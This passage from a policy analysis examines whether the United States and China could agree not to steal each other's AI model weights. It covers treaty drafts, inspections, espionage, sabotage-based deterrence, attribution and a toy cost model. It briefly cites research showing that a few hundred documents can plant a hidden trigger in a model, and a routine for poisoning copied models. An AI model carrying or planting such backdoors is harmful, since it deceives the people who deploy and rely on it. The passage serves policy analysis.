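| Article | What it provides | Would it stop a member's spies? |
|---|---|---|
| IV, on training | Inspectors may examine code and data under supervision but may not take data away | Only spies working as inspectors |
| VIII, on research | Members may not procure or share prohibited research | Perhaps, if they were after a banned method |
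| X, on information | The technical body protects the commercial and state secrets it receives | No, since it covers only what the body holds |
| XIII, on reviews | Members get no access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees | Only on a broad reading |

Article XIII comes closest to a ban on stealing models. Read alone, its statement that members "will not gain access to AI models they did not train" would rule out theft. But the statement appears in a paragraph about tests that the technical body runs, so it probably covers only what members can learn from those tests.

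Article X is also hard to reconcile with that rule, because it requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, unfiltered. Under Article IV, the body can demand copies of a model during training, including the finished version. If such a copy counts as information, each government could obtain the other's new models from the inspectors and would not need to steal them. These would normally be models trained below the ceiling, not the strongest in existence, but their owners would still want to know whether they could be shared. A line excluding weights from the duty to share would settle this.

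The draft also encourages members to monitor each other with their own intelligence services and permits them to use cyber capabilities to do so. Any ban on theft would have to allow this monitoring.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. Fear of such leaks has damaged arms control before. In the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention because inspections might expose trade secrets. A treaty that lets foreign inspectors into laboratories needs a no-theft rule more than one that doesn't, because companies will resist inspections they see as cover for espionage.

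### Accords that end, and accords modelled on the nuclear treaty

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, starts from a similar limit on training computation and asks when it should end. Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries sign. The limit would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or let it lapse. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, so that members could respond if an outsider suddenly started to catch up. Four months is roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre.

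Finke does not discuss theft, but the paper's review of earlier treaties is relevant to any no-theft clause in a larger accord. None of the agreements Finke reviewed, including the main nuclear arms treaties and the Paris climate agreement, sets out conditions that would show the treaty had achieved its purpose and could end. They mostly explain how a dissatisfied state can leave.

Other proposals take the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as their model. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and inspectors check that their civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. The fullest of these proposals is the "Secure Chips Agreement", which Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, describes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Participating states would export the most advanced AI chips in large quantities only to countries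 that met an international agency's safety and security standards. A country that fell short would lose its supply until it complied. Since chips go out of date within a few years, a country could not protect itself for long by stockpiling them.

Belfield's agreement would use engineering to make theft harder. The participating states produce all the most advanced chips, so they could require security features that make it difficult to copy a model while it is running. But the agreement contains no mutual promise not to steal, and the United States and China, the most likely parties to such a promise, would not both belong to it. Belfield expects the agency that sets the standards to consist of American allies without China, partly because those allies worry about Chinese espionage. The agreement could therefore only defend against any theft by China.

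Copying the wording of the NPT would not help much either. The treaty forbids states without nuclear weapons to manufacture or "otherwise acquire" them, and in an AI treaty those words would cover theft. But they would bind only countries without frontier models. The United States and China would both be exempt, as the United States and the Soviet Union were in 1968, so the promise would protect them from theft by third countries but not by each other.

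### Why a limit on training makes theft more tempting

Today a stolen model soon loses much of its value because developers keep building better ones. Finke estimates the American lead over China at about seven months. If so, Chinese intelligence services that copied the best American model would have it roughly seven months before Chinese developers built an equal.

A ceiling on training computation would increase the time developers could save by stealing a model. Suppose an American laboratory had trained a model with 10^26 operations before an accord set the ceiling at 10^24. Chinese developers could no longer match it by using as much computation. If training methods kept improving threefold each year, developers working at the ceiling would need a little over four years to make up the hundredfold difference, since four years would bring an 81-fold improvement. Stealing the model would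 save them that time, instead of seven months.

This calculation is rough. China would still have strong models from before the accord, and its developers could train them somewhat further. But the gap would close much more slowly than it does now. If the research restrictions Scher and colleagues propose worked as intended, training methods would hardly improve either, and the stolen model would keep most of its value while the accord lasted.

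An accord like Finke's, which limits computation but not research, would also make training methods more worth stealing. Developers could legally build stronger models only by improving their methods and data, and one secret that cut the necessary computation to a third would be equivalent to a year of ordinary progress. A promise that covered only weights would not prohibit stealing such secrets.

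Inspectors might not notice a stolen model. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, their main task is to make sure that chips are not training new models, and members may keep running old ones. A stolen model answering questions would look much like a legitimate one. Inspectors could catch it by rerunning the work a data centre had declared, because they would need the model itself to do so. But the draft allows lighter inspection of sensitive facilities, such as those of armed forces and intelligence agencies, where a stolen model would most likely be running.

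The thief could also improve the model. The draft limits further training of old models to 10^23 operations. Sixteen H100s, the most a member could legally keep together outside the declared facilities, could perform that many in about ten weeks. Members are supposed to report training on that scale, but inspectors would have little chance of detecting it on so few chips. The largest models might not fit in the chips' memory, which would limit this route somewhat.

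An accord could reduce the demand for stolen models in another way. Governments would probably sign one only if they feared much stronger AI, and each would then have less reason to fear that the other was about to pull ahead. This effect, if real, applies mainly to the race towards future systems. A government that accepted a ban on superintelligence could still want the best existing tool for finding weaknesses in foreign software, and the ban would prevent its own laboratories from building a better one.

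A state that stole a model would also keep the gain after the accord ended. If Finke's accord lapsed after five years, a state that had copied its rival's best model in the fourth year could be level with the leader when competition resumed. Finke warns that developers who expect the limits to lapse might use the remaining time to prepare, and stealing a model would be an efficient way to do so.

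Scher and colleagues propose stricter terms for a state that leaves. It would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. It could still face sabotage or military strikes if it resumed dangerous work. In theory, a state that had stolen a model would then lack the hardware to run it. But it could buy or build chips later, and nobody can confirm that a state has deleted its last copy of a model.

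Negotiators could make the no-theft article outlast the rest of the accord, so that a state that left would still be barred from using models it had stolen while a member. This would be difficult to enforce, but it would give the victim a clear legal complaint that it would not have if all the state's obligations ended when it left.

### What a trailing state would get

Officials could agree on a narrow pledge quickly, without settling disputes about chips, inspections or superintelligence. But a country that is behind in AI would get little for signing. China would probably give up more than it gained, because its developers publish most of their models anyway. It might sign to avoid sanctions, as it apparently did in 2015, but a government that signs under threat has less reason to keep its promise once the threat fades.

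A wider package could offer China something it wants, most obviously chips. Belfield's agreement is built on that exchange and would, in principle, free China from the present controls if it met the standards. But *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), published on the eve of the May summit, rejects any deal that eases chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, also considers a grand bargain over AI competition neither realistic nor desirable. MacCarthy and Schonander want chip controls kept out of the talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official whom they quote, agrees, but he hopes for an agreement that puts some limits on both countries' AI.

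One argument against linking the two subjects draws on the first official US-China AI talks, held in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy officials who, according to Singer, wanted the chip controls lifted. The talks achieved little. Singer concludes that the next round should stay narrow and deal with dangers that both sides accept as real. But the talks could also suggest that China expects something in return for cooperating. If so, a narrow request to stop stealing would do no better than a narrow request to discuss safety.

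Access to American models is a second thing the United States could offer in return, but the supervised use of Mythos that one writer suggested in April became politically unacceptable in Washington within months. Help with safety is easier to offer. Singer would have the two countries share ways of organising "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave before its release, but would not have them share specialist knowledge of subjects like biology or the prompts that draw out sensitive data. American officials could accept that, but it would give China little incentive to make the promise. Shanghai AI Lab already runs its own tests for extreme risks, and a co-founder of Anthropic called its results similar to his company's.

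The largest concession the United States could offer in exchange for the promise would be a limit on training. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up America's technological lead, and this could be worth more to Beijing than a shipment of chips. But the draft would let American companies keep the closed models they had already trained, so it would stop the American lead from growing while making it harder for China to close. China would probably either demand a share in the best existing models or delay signing until its own had caught up. If it signed without a share and before catching up, it would have an unusually strong motive to steal, so an accord that limits training needs a no-theft article more than any other form of agreement does.

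A dispute over one part of a package can bring down the others. Under the draft, the Executive Council decides by consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. If one accused the other of stealing a model, the accused could block both the inspection and the finding of a violation. The victim could then accept the theft or leave the agreement, and leaving would end its own promise to limit training, which is meant to protect against superintelligence.

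The no-theft article could also collapse over a dispute unrelated to theft. Several arms treaties in Finke's review ended or weakened for reasons a no-theft article could not have influenced. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing threats from terrorists and "rogue" states, not Russian cheating. Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty, alleging American violations, and the treaty has since expired.

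Negotiators could reduce the risk by agreeing to the promises together but putting them in separate legal texts. Scher and colleagues expect governments to divide their draft among several agreements, as they did with nuclear weapons, where the inspection agency, the NPT and the arms reduction treaties each have their own text. A short no-theft pledge signed alongside a limit on training could survive if the limit lapsed, and a dispute over a stolen model would not automatically reopen the limit. But separation would also give governments less reason to keep the pledge, because one that stole a model would not risk losing its chips or its protection from a rival's next model.

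## Could states forbid theft and still watch each other's AI programmes?

States could probably forbid copying each other's models and still watch each other's laboratories, though the ban would be awkward to word. A ban on every break-in would be simpler to write, but both governments would lose one of their main ways of learning what the other is building. The draft treaty against superintelligence depends on that knowledge, since it encourages members to monitor each other with their own intelligence services. Plans to deter a rival from building dangerous AI depend on it even more.

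A broad ban would probably hinder Chinese intelligence more than American. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that American laboratories have been lax about security. Leading Chinese firms are probably harder to infiltrate, because they have close ties to a government that faces few limits on domestic surveillance. Americans can also download many Chinese models, although a published model reveals little about what its developer is training now. Beijing might therefore suspect that Washington wanted the ban to stop China from monitoring American AI programmes.

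### Deterrence that depends on spies

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect neither superpower to let the other build superintelligence alone. A government that saw its rival getting close would sabotage the project, by hacking if possible and by attacking data centres if necessary. Since both sides know this, neither should try to build it alone. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

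For the threat to work, each government must know which projects its rival is running and how close they are to something dangerous. It must be able to tell a data centre training a new model from one running existing models for customers. It must also learn all this early enough to act.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to learn much about each other's AI programmes through espionage, because they think it implausible that laboratories could keep out a superpower's spies. The threat of sabotage would also give each government leverage to demand inspections and so rely less on spies. Hendrycks and colleagues rank stealing a rival's weights as a more serious hostile act than spying on it.

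*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls a similar scenario "Threat of Sabotage". Each country must detect and stop dangerous work within its rival's "breakout time", the time the rival would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. If a laboratory could pass that level in six months, a foreign government that took eight months to notice and intervene would be too late. AI systems that could automate AI research might make breakout times very short, even for a country with few chips.

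The scenario also requires laboratories to be secure enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but open enough for rival governments to follow their progress and interfere with it. That is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, about where the *Financial Times* report placed OpenAI and Anthropic. But a laboratory at SL3 could not expect to stop a leading intelligence service from stealing its weights.

Secrecy can make the arrangement fail in two ways. In an AI Frontiers scenario, American analysts see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence, which could lead to an unnecessary attack. Or they might miss a new design that needs few chips, and do nothing until it is too late. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised many American officials in January 2025, so the second mistake is plausible. A frightened, unsure government has a reason to attack first,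 and its rival knows this.

If both sides kept a promise never to break into laboratories, they would also give up the mildest forms of sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on threats to launch missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. A ban on intrusion could have the same effect.

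This kind of deterrence may not be worth protecting. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates its risk of war as high and doubts that it would be stable, and someone who agrees might not mind if a no-theft commitment undermined it. But an agreement to limit training would require much of the same knowledge about other states' AI programmes, so the conflict between forbidding theft and watching those programmes would remain even if nobody threatened sabotage.

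### What states could see without breaking in

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews ways for governments to check each other's AI work with some cooperation from the inspected country. The table shows what the main methods would reveal.

| Method | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | How many declared chips a data centre holds, and whether any leave |
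| Chips report their own location | Roughly where each chip is, without a visit |
| Owners log what their chips do, and inspectors rerun some of the work | Whether enough unexplained chip time remains for a forbidden training run |
| Inspectors measure power use and other outward signs | Possibly, whether chips are training a model or answering users |
| Both sides test a model in a secure computing environment | How that model performs, without exposing its weights |
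| Officials interview staff and protect whistleblowers | Many things, including working practices and chip production |

These methods would mostly reveal quantities. Only interviews and whistleblowers seem likely to uncover a better training method, the kind of advance that AI Frontiers warns a rival would miss. American arms controllers had a similar problem with missiles. A declassified paper released by the NRO, the agency that runs American spy satellites, says that limits on the quality of weapons are usually harder to verify than limits on their number. For example, counting missile-defence complexes is easier than checking that nobody has upgraded ordinary air defences to do the same job.

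Inspectors can also check only the sites they know about. Scher and Thiergart think that secret data centres may be hard to detect, so they would track chips from the factory onwards. A government would still want its spies to look for chips that the tracking had missed.

Most of the technical methods need years of development, although Scher and Thiergart think physical access to data centres can often substitute for them. If governments banned all intrusion before agreeing on inspections, they would lose their present source of knowledge and have nothing to replace it.

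A ban on theft could also make inspections work better. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could monitor everything a model does if strong security kept its weights inside one data centre. Inspectors there would not see what a stolen copy did in another country.

### Looking without copying

An obvious compromise is to let each side's spies look but not copy. The distinction is reasonably clear for weights, because a spy can learn how strong a model is from test results, internal messages and training schedules, which are tiny compared with the weights.

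During a break-in, the victim would often be unable to tell monitoring from theft. Suppose OpenAI's security staff find that someone has used an engineer's password to enter the network and is exploring the servers that hold its models. The intruder could be a spy checking that OpenAI had respected a limit on training, or a thief preparing to copy the newest model. The staff would shut the intruder out at once and might never learn which it was. They could be fairly confident it was theft only if their records showed that a great deal of data had already left the network.

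The same access can be useful for sabotage, because someone who can read the records of a training run may also be able to corrupt the run. Governments that relied on the threat of sabotage would have reason to hide software in each other's laboratories in advance. A victim who discovered this software could not easily tell whether the intruder meant to watch, copy or destroy.

The rule would hardly work for know-how, since a researcher who has read a rival's training method can use it without keeping the file. AI Frontiers describes "a fine line" between spying to follow a rival's progress and stealing secrets to beat that rival. For training methods there may be no line, because an analyst has to understand a new method to judge how much it will help the rival.

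Drafters could instead forbid certain uses of what spies obtain, which would extend the idea behind a ban on giving stolen weights to companies. Spies could then look at anything, but the victim would probably need its own spies to detect a violation.

A rule that bans only the theft of model weights seems the most practical choice. It would protect a laboratory's most valuable asset and let intelligence services keep monitoring other states' AI progress. Laboratories would still have to assume that every intruder had come to steal the weights.

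### What spy satellites suggest

Arms control offers a precedent for a treaty that allows espionage. Article XII of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) had the United States and the Soviet Union check compliance using "national technical means of verification", which Krepon (2010), in *National Blindness & National Technical Means*, calls a polite way of saying "spy satellites". Each side promised not to interfere with the other's technical means or use deliberate concealment that impeded verification.

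The two governments never defined the phrase, in this treaty or in several later ones, according to *Technology and politics*, a chapter in a 1985 study of verification by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Gleason (2020) lists reasons for this, including protecting secret sources and methods, leaving room for new technology, and keeping a potential cheat unsure of what the other side can see. An AI accord could use a similarly vague phrase for the same reasons.

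The vagueness let a government refuse to protect any method it did not recognise. The Soviet Union maintained that satellites could lawfully check compliance with a treaty but not gather military intelligence, even though the same photograph served both purposes. The superpowers never settled the point, but it seldom mattered because photographing a missile silo did not give either side the other's missile.

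Hacking into a laboratory is more like flying a spy plane over a country than watching it from orbit. In 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 that was photographing its missile bases. Three years later it quietly dropped its objection to satellites. SIPRI judges that it probably did so because it found its own useful. Satellites stay out of national airspace, and attacking one is difficult and openly hostile, whereas a hacker enters the victim's property and nobody would consider it aggressive to throw him out. The 1972 treaty protected only methods consistent with "generally recognized principles of international law", which could hardly include breaking into a company's servers.

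A closer parallel is telemetry, the data that a missile sends by radio during a test flight. The other side could intercept it to estimate how much weight the missile could carry and how accurate it was. The SALT II treaty of 1979 limited the weight but not the accuracy. The Soviet Union began encrypting its telemetry in the mid-1970s, and SALT II allowed each side to encrypt unless doing so impeded verification. When the Americans complained, Soviet officials reportedly asked exactly which data the Americans needed. The Americans were reluctant to answer because that would have revealed how their interception worked.

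An AI accord with a similar clause would probably lead to the same argument about laboratory security. A company that isolated its training systems from the internet to keep criminals out would also keep out the spies checking on it. The other government could accuse it of concealment, and its own government would reply that this was ordinary security. Negotiators would do better to let laboratories protect themselves as well as they can and to rely on inspections for the necessary information.

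Even friendly activity could look like a violation. When American officials considered a ban on testing missiles that release several warheads, they had to ask how it would affect their own spy satellites, which dropped capsules of film back to Earth. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* quotes an officer who concluded that neither weight, propulsion nor time of release distinguished the capsules from warheads reliably enough to define a ban that either side could verify.

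Permission to watch can also end suddenly. *US Missile Warning Sats Fair Game If No New START* (Breaking Defense, 2019) warned that the ban on interfering with satellites would disappear if the New START nuclear treaty expired, as it did in February 2026. Moscow declared that neither Russia nor the United States was still bound by the treaty (AFP, *China shuns calls to enter nuclear talks after US-Russia treaty lapses*, 2026). The White House spokeswoman said she knew of no agreement to keep observing its terms (Tandon, *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends*, 2026).

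Russia refused inspections under New START while the treaty was in force. Spying, unlike inspection, doesn't need the host's consent, which is a good reason for an AI accord not to rely on inspections alone.

### Would leaks on both sides keep the rivalry steady?

Some people in online discussions of AI strategy suggest that poor security might be helpful. If the United States and China both leaked or spied on each other enough, neither could gain a decisive lead, and each would know roughly where the other stood. Shared data centres for inspections might also be easier to arrange, since governments that assumed their secrets were already out would have less to lose. Proponents make this argument tentatively and admit that the balance would not be very stable.

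Relying on leaks to watch each other's AI programmes would require both sides to keep leaking, and neither government wants to. In a June 2026 memorandum, the American government told agencies to help companies protect their models. If one country fixed its security sooner than the other, leaks would begin to widen the gap between them. Chinese laboratories already seem harder to enter than American ones, so the leaks may never have been balanced.

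Even if states shared models, the United States would still have far more chips. If AI systems did most of the work of improving AI, American laboratories could run many more copies of the same stolen or shared model and pull ahead again. A decisive lead is also most likely when progress is fast, and a stolen copy a few months old might then offer little protection.

Leaks would also spread beyond the two governments. If criminals' hacking abilities grow as fast as the scientists at the London dialogue expected, criminals may soon be able to break into a laboratory that Chinese intelligence can enter today. There may be no level of security that keeps them out while still letting responsible spies in.

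Finally, a government that knows its rival is reading its laboratories' files can plant false ones. According to AI Frontiers, a country might understate its progress to avoid sabotage. False test results could reassure a rival that ought to be worried, or alarm it for no reason. Inspectors who counted the chips and tested the model themselves would be harder to fool.

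## Would rival states keep the promise?

Hardly anyone has publicly discussed whether states would keep a promise not to steal AI models, because hardly anyone has proposed one. The best-known sceptics wrote about US-China AI agreements in general. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire doubts that Beijing would honour an agreement on AI safety. He led US policy on AI and China in the Biden White House and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations. In *AI Dialogue with China*, the R Street Institute warns against any binding limit on AI development. Both wrote shortly before the May 2026 summit. Lohn testified about theft in April 2026 but did not consider whether China would keep a new promise.

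### Would China give up a way of catching up?

McGuire estimates that China is eight months behind the United States in AI and believes it can close the gap. In his view, Beijing worries more about falling further behind than about terrorists with dangerous models, so it will either refuse any measure that slows it down or accept one and ignore it. He adds that Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they partly blame the Soviet decline on concessions to Washington. China also never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. Nine months after that crisis, Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests, their first substantive nuclear agreements.

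McGuire's argument applies at least as well to agreements against theft as to safety rules, because stealing a model is one of the fastest ways to catch up. He considers chip smuggling and distillation part of a Chinese campaign to steal American technology.

But a no-theft commitment would require much less than the agreements he has in mind. China could still train models of any size, hire engineers and study published research. A government that would never accept a limit on training might agree not to steal models, especially if its companies were doing well without stolen ones.

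McGuire also thinks the two countries will rarely give up a military use of AI. He says their 2024 understanding that humans will decide on the use of nuclear weapons is probably "a class of one". In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If so, the two governments have extended their understanding well beyond nuclear weapons in two years. But China's state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). An army also gives up little by keeping a human involved, whereas an intelligence service that gave up theft could lose one of its best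 sources.

### Leaving openly and cheating in secret

The R Street Institute bases its warning on two treaties. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the tonnage of their battleships. Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934 and then built warships without regard to the limits, while the others had spent years designing their navies around them. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in the world. The institute expects an AI treaty to be vulnerable to both withdrawal and secret violation, because outsiders cannot tell a research programme that complies from one that doesn't.

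Neither kind of failure would do as much harm if the promise covered only theft. If China left a no-theft commitment after five years, American laboratories would still have trained the same models on the same chips. American agencies might need years to regain access to Chinese laboratories, but that would be a smaller setback than having built the wrong navy.

Secret cheating would be more serious, since China could take American models while American agencies stayed out of Chinese laboratories. But China could also take them if there were no promise, so the United States would lose only the intelligence it had given up and the protection of any precautions its laboratories had dropped.

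The institute opposes enforceable limits but accepts voluntary norms that do not hold back American companies. A political pledge against theft could be one such norm.

*Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a forum essay, describes a slower way an AI treaty might fail in China. Regulators enforce the treaty at first, then give way to laboratories and local officials, who under-report some training runs and rig some tests. This worry applies more to theft by contractors than to theft by a central intelligence service, which does not answer to local officials. A ministry in Beijing could stop stealing models while a provincial office kept buying from the same hackers, and the victim would see no difference.

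### When theft pays

A small calculation helps to show which of these arguments matter most. Suppose a state gains G by stealing a model. It has a chance p of being caught. If caught, it suffers a penalty S and also loses R, the value of the other side's restraint, because the victim no longer feels bound. Theft pays when

G > p × (S + R)

The numbers here are invented for illustration. If p is 0.3, S is 150 and R is 50, the expected loss from theft is 0.3 × 200, or 60. A trailing state that would gain 100 from its rival's model steals it, but a leading state that would gain only 10, because it already has a better model, does not. The trailing state is deterred only once p passes 0.5, when the expected loss passes 100.

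The promise provides little extra deterrence in this example. A thief could face sanctions without any promise, so the expected cost would already be 0.3 × 150, or 45. The promise adds 15 by giving the thief something else to lose, so it changes the decision only for states that would gain between 45 and 60 from the theft. It would do more if it also made penalties heavier or thefts easier to prove.

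| Change to the example | Expected cost of theft | Does the trailing state steal? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | Yes |
| There is no promise, so R is 0 | 45 | Yes |
| The chance of being caught rises to 0.6 | 120 | No |
| The penalty doubles to 300 | 105 | No, but only just |
| The other side's restraint is worth 150 | 90 | Yes |
| The gain triples to 300 | 60 | Yes, even if it is certain to be caught |

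Governments do not calculate this neatly, and officials who run spies may never be hurt by sanctions on exporters. The formula also treats theft as a single decision, although R consists of benefits that arrive over many years. A government that expected one stolen model to decide the race would care little about what came afterwards.

### What a stolen model is worth

Lohn calls China's incentives to steal American AI "mixed". He says American companies are racing to build the most capable systems regardless of cost, while Chinese companies are trying to reach the most users with cheap models that are good enough. China blocks American AI services. The US commerce secretary told senators that, by April, China had not bought any of the advanced chips Washington had recently allowed it to buy. Beijing may also fear that foreign models carry their designers' opinions or hidden triggers. Lohn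 mentions research in which about 250 documents were enough to plant a trigger, and leaked Anthropic code that included a routine for poisoning models built to copy its product.

These are good reasons for China not to build its economy on a stolen American model. They matter less to a military hacking unit, which could test the model on isolated computers and use it only to look for flaws in foreign software. Lohn thinks that China had limited motives to steal until recently, but that its motives are growing because of these cyber abilities. Companies are also writing down more of their employees' practical knowledge so that AI systems can use it, which gives hackers more to copy.

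Lohn sees hacking as one of several ways China acquires technology, along with hiring experts and buying data. A break-in adds less if these other methods work. Stopping distillation, smuggling and recruitment could therefore make stealing weights more attractive.

McGuire's remedy has the same problem. He wants export controls tight enough to widen the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He expects a frightened Beijing to negotiate seriously and then comply, since superior American AI would detect cheating. But a model two years ahead is worth more to a thief than one eight months ahead. If the gain from theft grew in proportion to the lead, it would triple to 300, while doubling both the penalty and the chance of being caught would raise the expected cost only to 210.

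McGuire could answer that China would get less out of a stolen model if it had few chips. He says China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms this year. That shortage would matter little to an intelligence service that wanted the model only for its own analysts.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) offers some evidence that the temptation to steal is strong. Theft of weights or training secrets was among the most common events across all the games. The players were not real officials and faced no real sanctions, so this shows mainly that theft is an obvious move.

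*Against racing to AGI* notes that thefts less ambitious than copying the weights could still erase much of a leader's lead. If a training method were worth 40 and the chance of being caught taking it were 0.1, the expected penalty would be 20, so the theft would be worthwhile.

### Would the victim notice, and whom would it blame?

A possible answer to the R Street Institute is that theft is easier to detect than secret development. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons on its own territory, but a thief has to enter the victim's network, where the victim keeps the records, and move a very large file out. Only a few organisations have frontier models, so each government knows which networks to watch. Andrade argues in China Focus that this small number is a reason to think an AI rule written now might hold, whereas tariffs and export controls came too late.

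Theft is not always easier to detect than hidden training. A large training project uses a great deal of electricity and many chips and researchers, and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats these as signs that could alert China that the United States was close to superintelligence. A careful thief can leave very little evidence.

A victim can investigate a theft by searching the records on its own computers at any time, without sending inspectors abroad or getting its rival's consent. Legislation could make American developers better at this. Lohn suggests that the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, might order them to report breaches.

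Some thefts would still go unnoticed. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) gives the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges for more than a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts and incompetent engineers. European researchers eventually found it. Copying a model could be even harder to notice because it damages nothing. If an employee carried the model out on a hard drive, the theft might not appear in the network records.

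Even a victim that knows of a theft may blame the wrong country. In 1998, American investigators traced intrusions into military computers to Abu Dhabi and at first suspected Iraq. The hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. According to American officials, Russian military hackers used North Korean internet addresses to shift suspicion at the 2018 Winter Olympics.

The chance of being caught is therefore the chance that the victim notices multiplied by the chance that it blames the right state. The example's 0.3 could be a 0.6 chance of noticing and a 0.5 chance of correct blame. Perfect detection would then raise the chance of being caught only to 0.5, not quite enough to deter the trailing state, while perfect attribution would raise it to 0.6, which is enough.

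Baliga and colleagues also show that deterrence weakens when innocent states are punished. Suppose China had a 0.1 chance of being blamed for a theft it did not commit. It would lose 20 on average even if it kept its promise, so stealing would add only 40 to its expected loss, and it would be deterred only once p passed 0.6. Wrongful blame is a danger for China because it is the obvious suspect in any theft from an American laboratory.

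Other thieves can exploit uncertainty about who stole a model. In Baliga and colleagues' game-theoretic model, when one state attacks more often, the others become less suspect and attack more too. Russia, for example, might steal an American model and leave Chinese tools behind. If the United States then punished China, it could destroy a promise that both countries were keeping.

AI could make attribution better or worse. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that AI systems could help investigators by processing a lot of evidence, but that attackers might all use similar tools or imitate each other's style. The accused can also dispute the findings, particularly if the victim keeps some of the evidence secret.

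### Would anyone punish the thief?

Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* describes Titan Rain, a series of intrusions in the early 2000s in which hackers took helicopter specifications, flight-planning software and designs for a Mars orbiter from American military networks. The United States did not retaliate because it could not be sure enough who was responsible.

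In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), Baliga and colleagues recommend retaliating hard when the source of an attack is clear and holding back when it isn't. They also find in their model that demanding too much certainty before retaliating can weaken deterrence. A no-theft commitment could state in advance the penalty for a well-documented theft and require only consultation in doubtful cases. The United States and China do not yet have a reliable way to consult. Their mechanism for warning each other of AI incidents was still not operational in mid-November 2026, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

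The usual American penalties are indictments and sanctions, which Washington also threatened over distillation in 2026. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) points out that these punish the theft afterward and do not protect the model. Allies also act under their own separate laws, so they do not jointly establish that the theft was unlawful. A written promise would at least give them an agreed violation to respond to.

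Allies could make the penalty heavier. VOA reports that the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and India, signed a declaration in November 2026 agreeing to work together to stop the theft of sensitive AI technology. China is not part of the declaration, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry responded by criticising closed and exclusive groupings. The declaration makes coordinated punishment somewhat more likely, but VOA does not report any specific penalty.

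McGuire's strategy of "maximum pressure" conflicts with this use of sanctions. If the United States closed every gap in its export controls before negotiations began, it would have fewer new penalties to deter China from breaking its promise, and S would shrink. The United States could instead offer to lift controls while China complied, but McGuire rejects loosening them to win cooperation.

### What China has to protect

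China would gain little for now from an American promise not to steal its models, because Chinese developers publish most of them. Even Moonshot's Kimi K3, one of the strongest, is free to download. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (The Wire China, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a prominent coding leaderboard within a day of its release in July 2026. *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate on Now*, also in The Wire China (2026), points out that researchers anywhere can inspect an openly published model, so no one has to trust its developer.

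Strong open models lower R, and if R were 0, the trailing state in the example would be deterred only once p passed two-thirds. But Kimi K3 also suggests that the American lead is small in at least some areas, and a smaller lead means a smaller G.

This could change soon, because on 16 October two Chinese ministries proposed requiring licences to export the weights and core technology of the most advanced models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists three criteria, any one of which would be enough: training with at least 10^26 operations, a size of at least two trillion parameters, or a place among the world's top ten. No released Chinese model was thought to have met the first criterion, and only four since mid-2024 had met the second. The rules would not cover technology that is already public.

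China's proposed export controls are not yet a ban on publishing model weights. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, and that the proposals were open for public comment until 15 November. It is unclear how the ministries would treat a company that posts its weights online. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) observed in August that Xi had endorsed both openness and control, and that the government had not decided how to balance them.

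If China kept its best models closed, it would have its own reason to want American restraint. In the example, raising R to 150 would deter the trailing state only if p were above one-third, so p = 0.3 would fall just short. More signatories could also raise R, since a thief would risk losing the restraint of several states at once. The Carnegie Endowment's study of the 2015 pledge found that the agreement between Washington and Beijing made a wider norm much easier to adopt.

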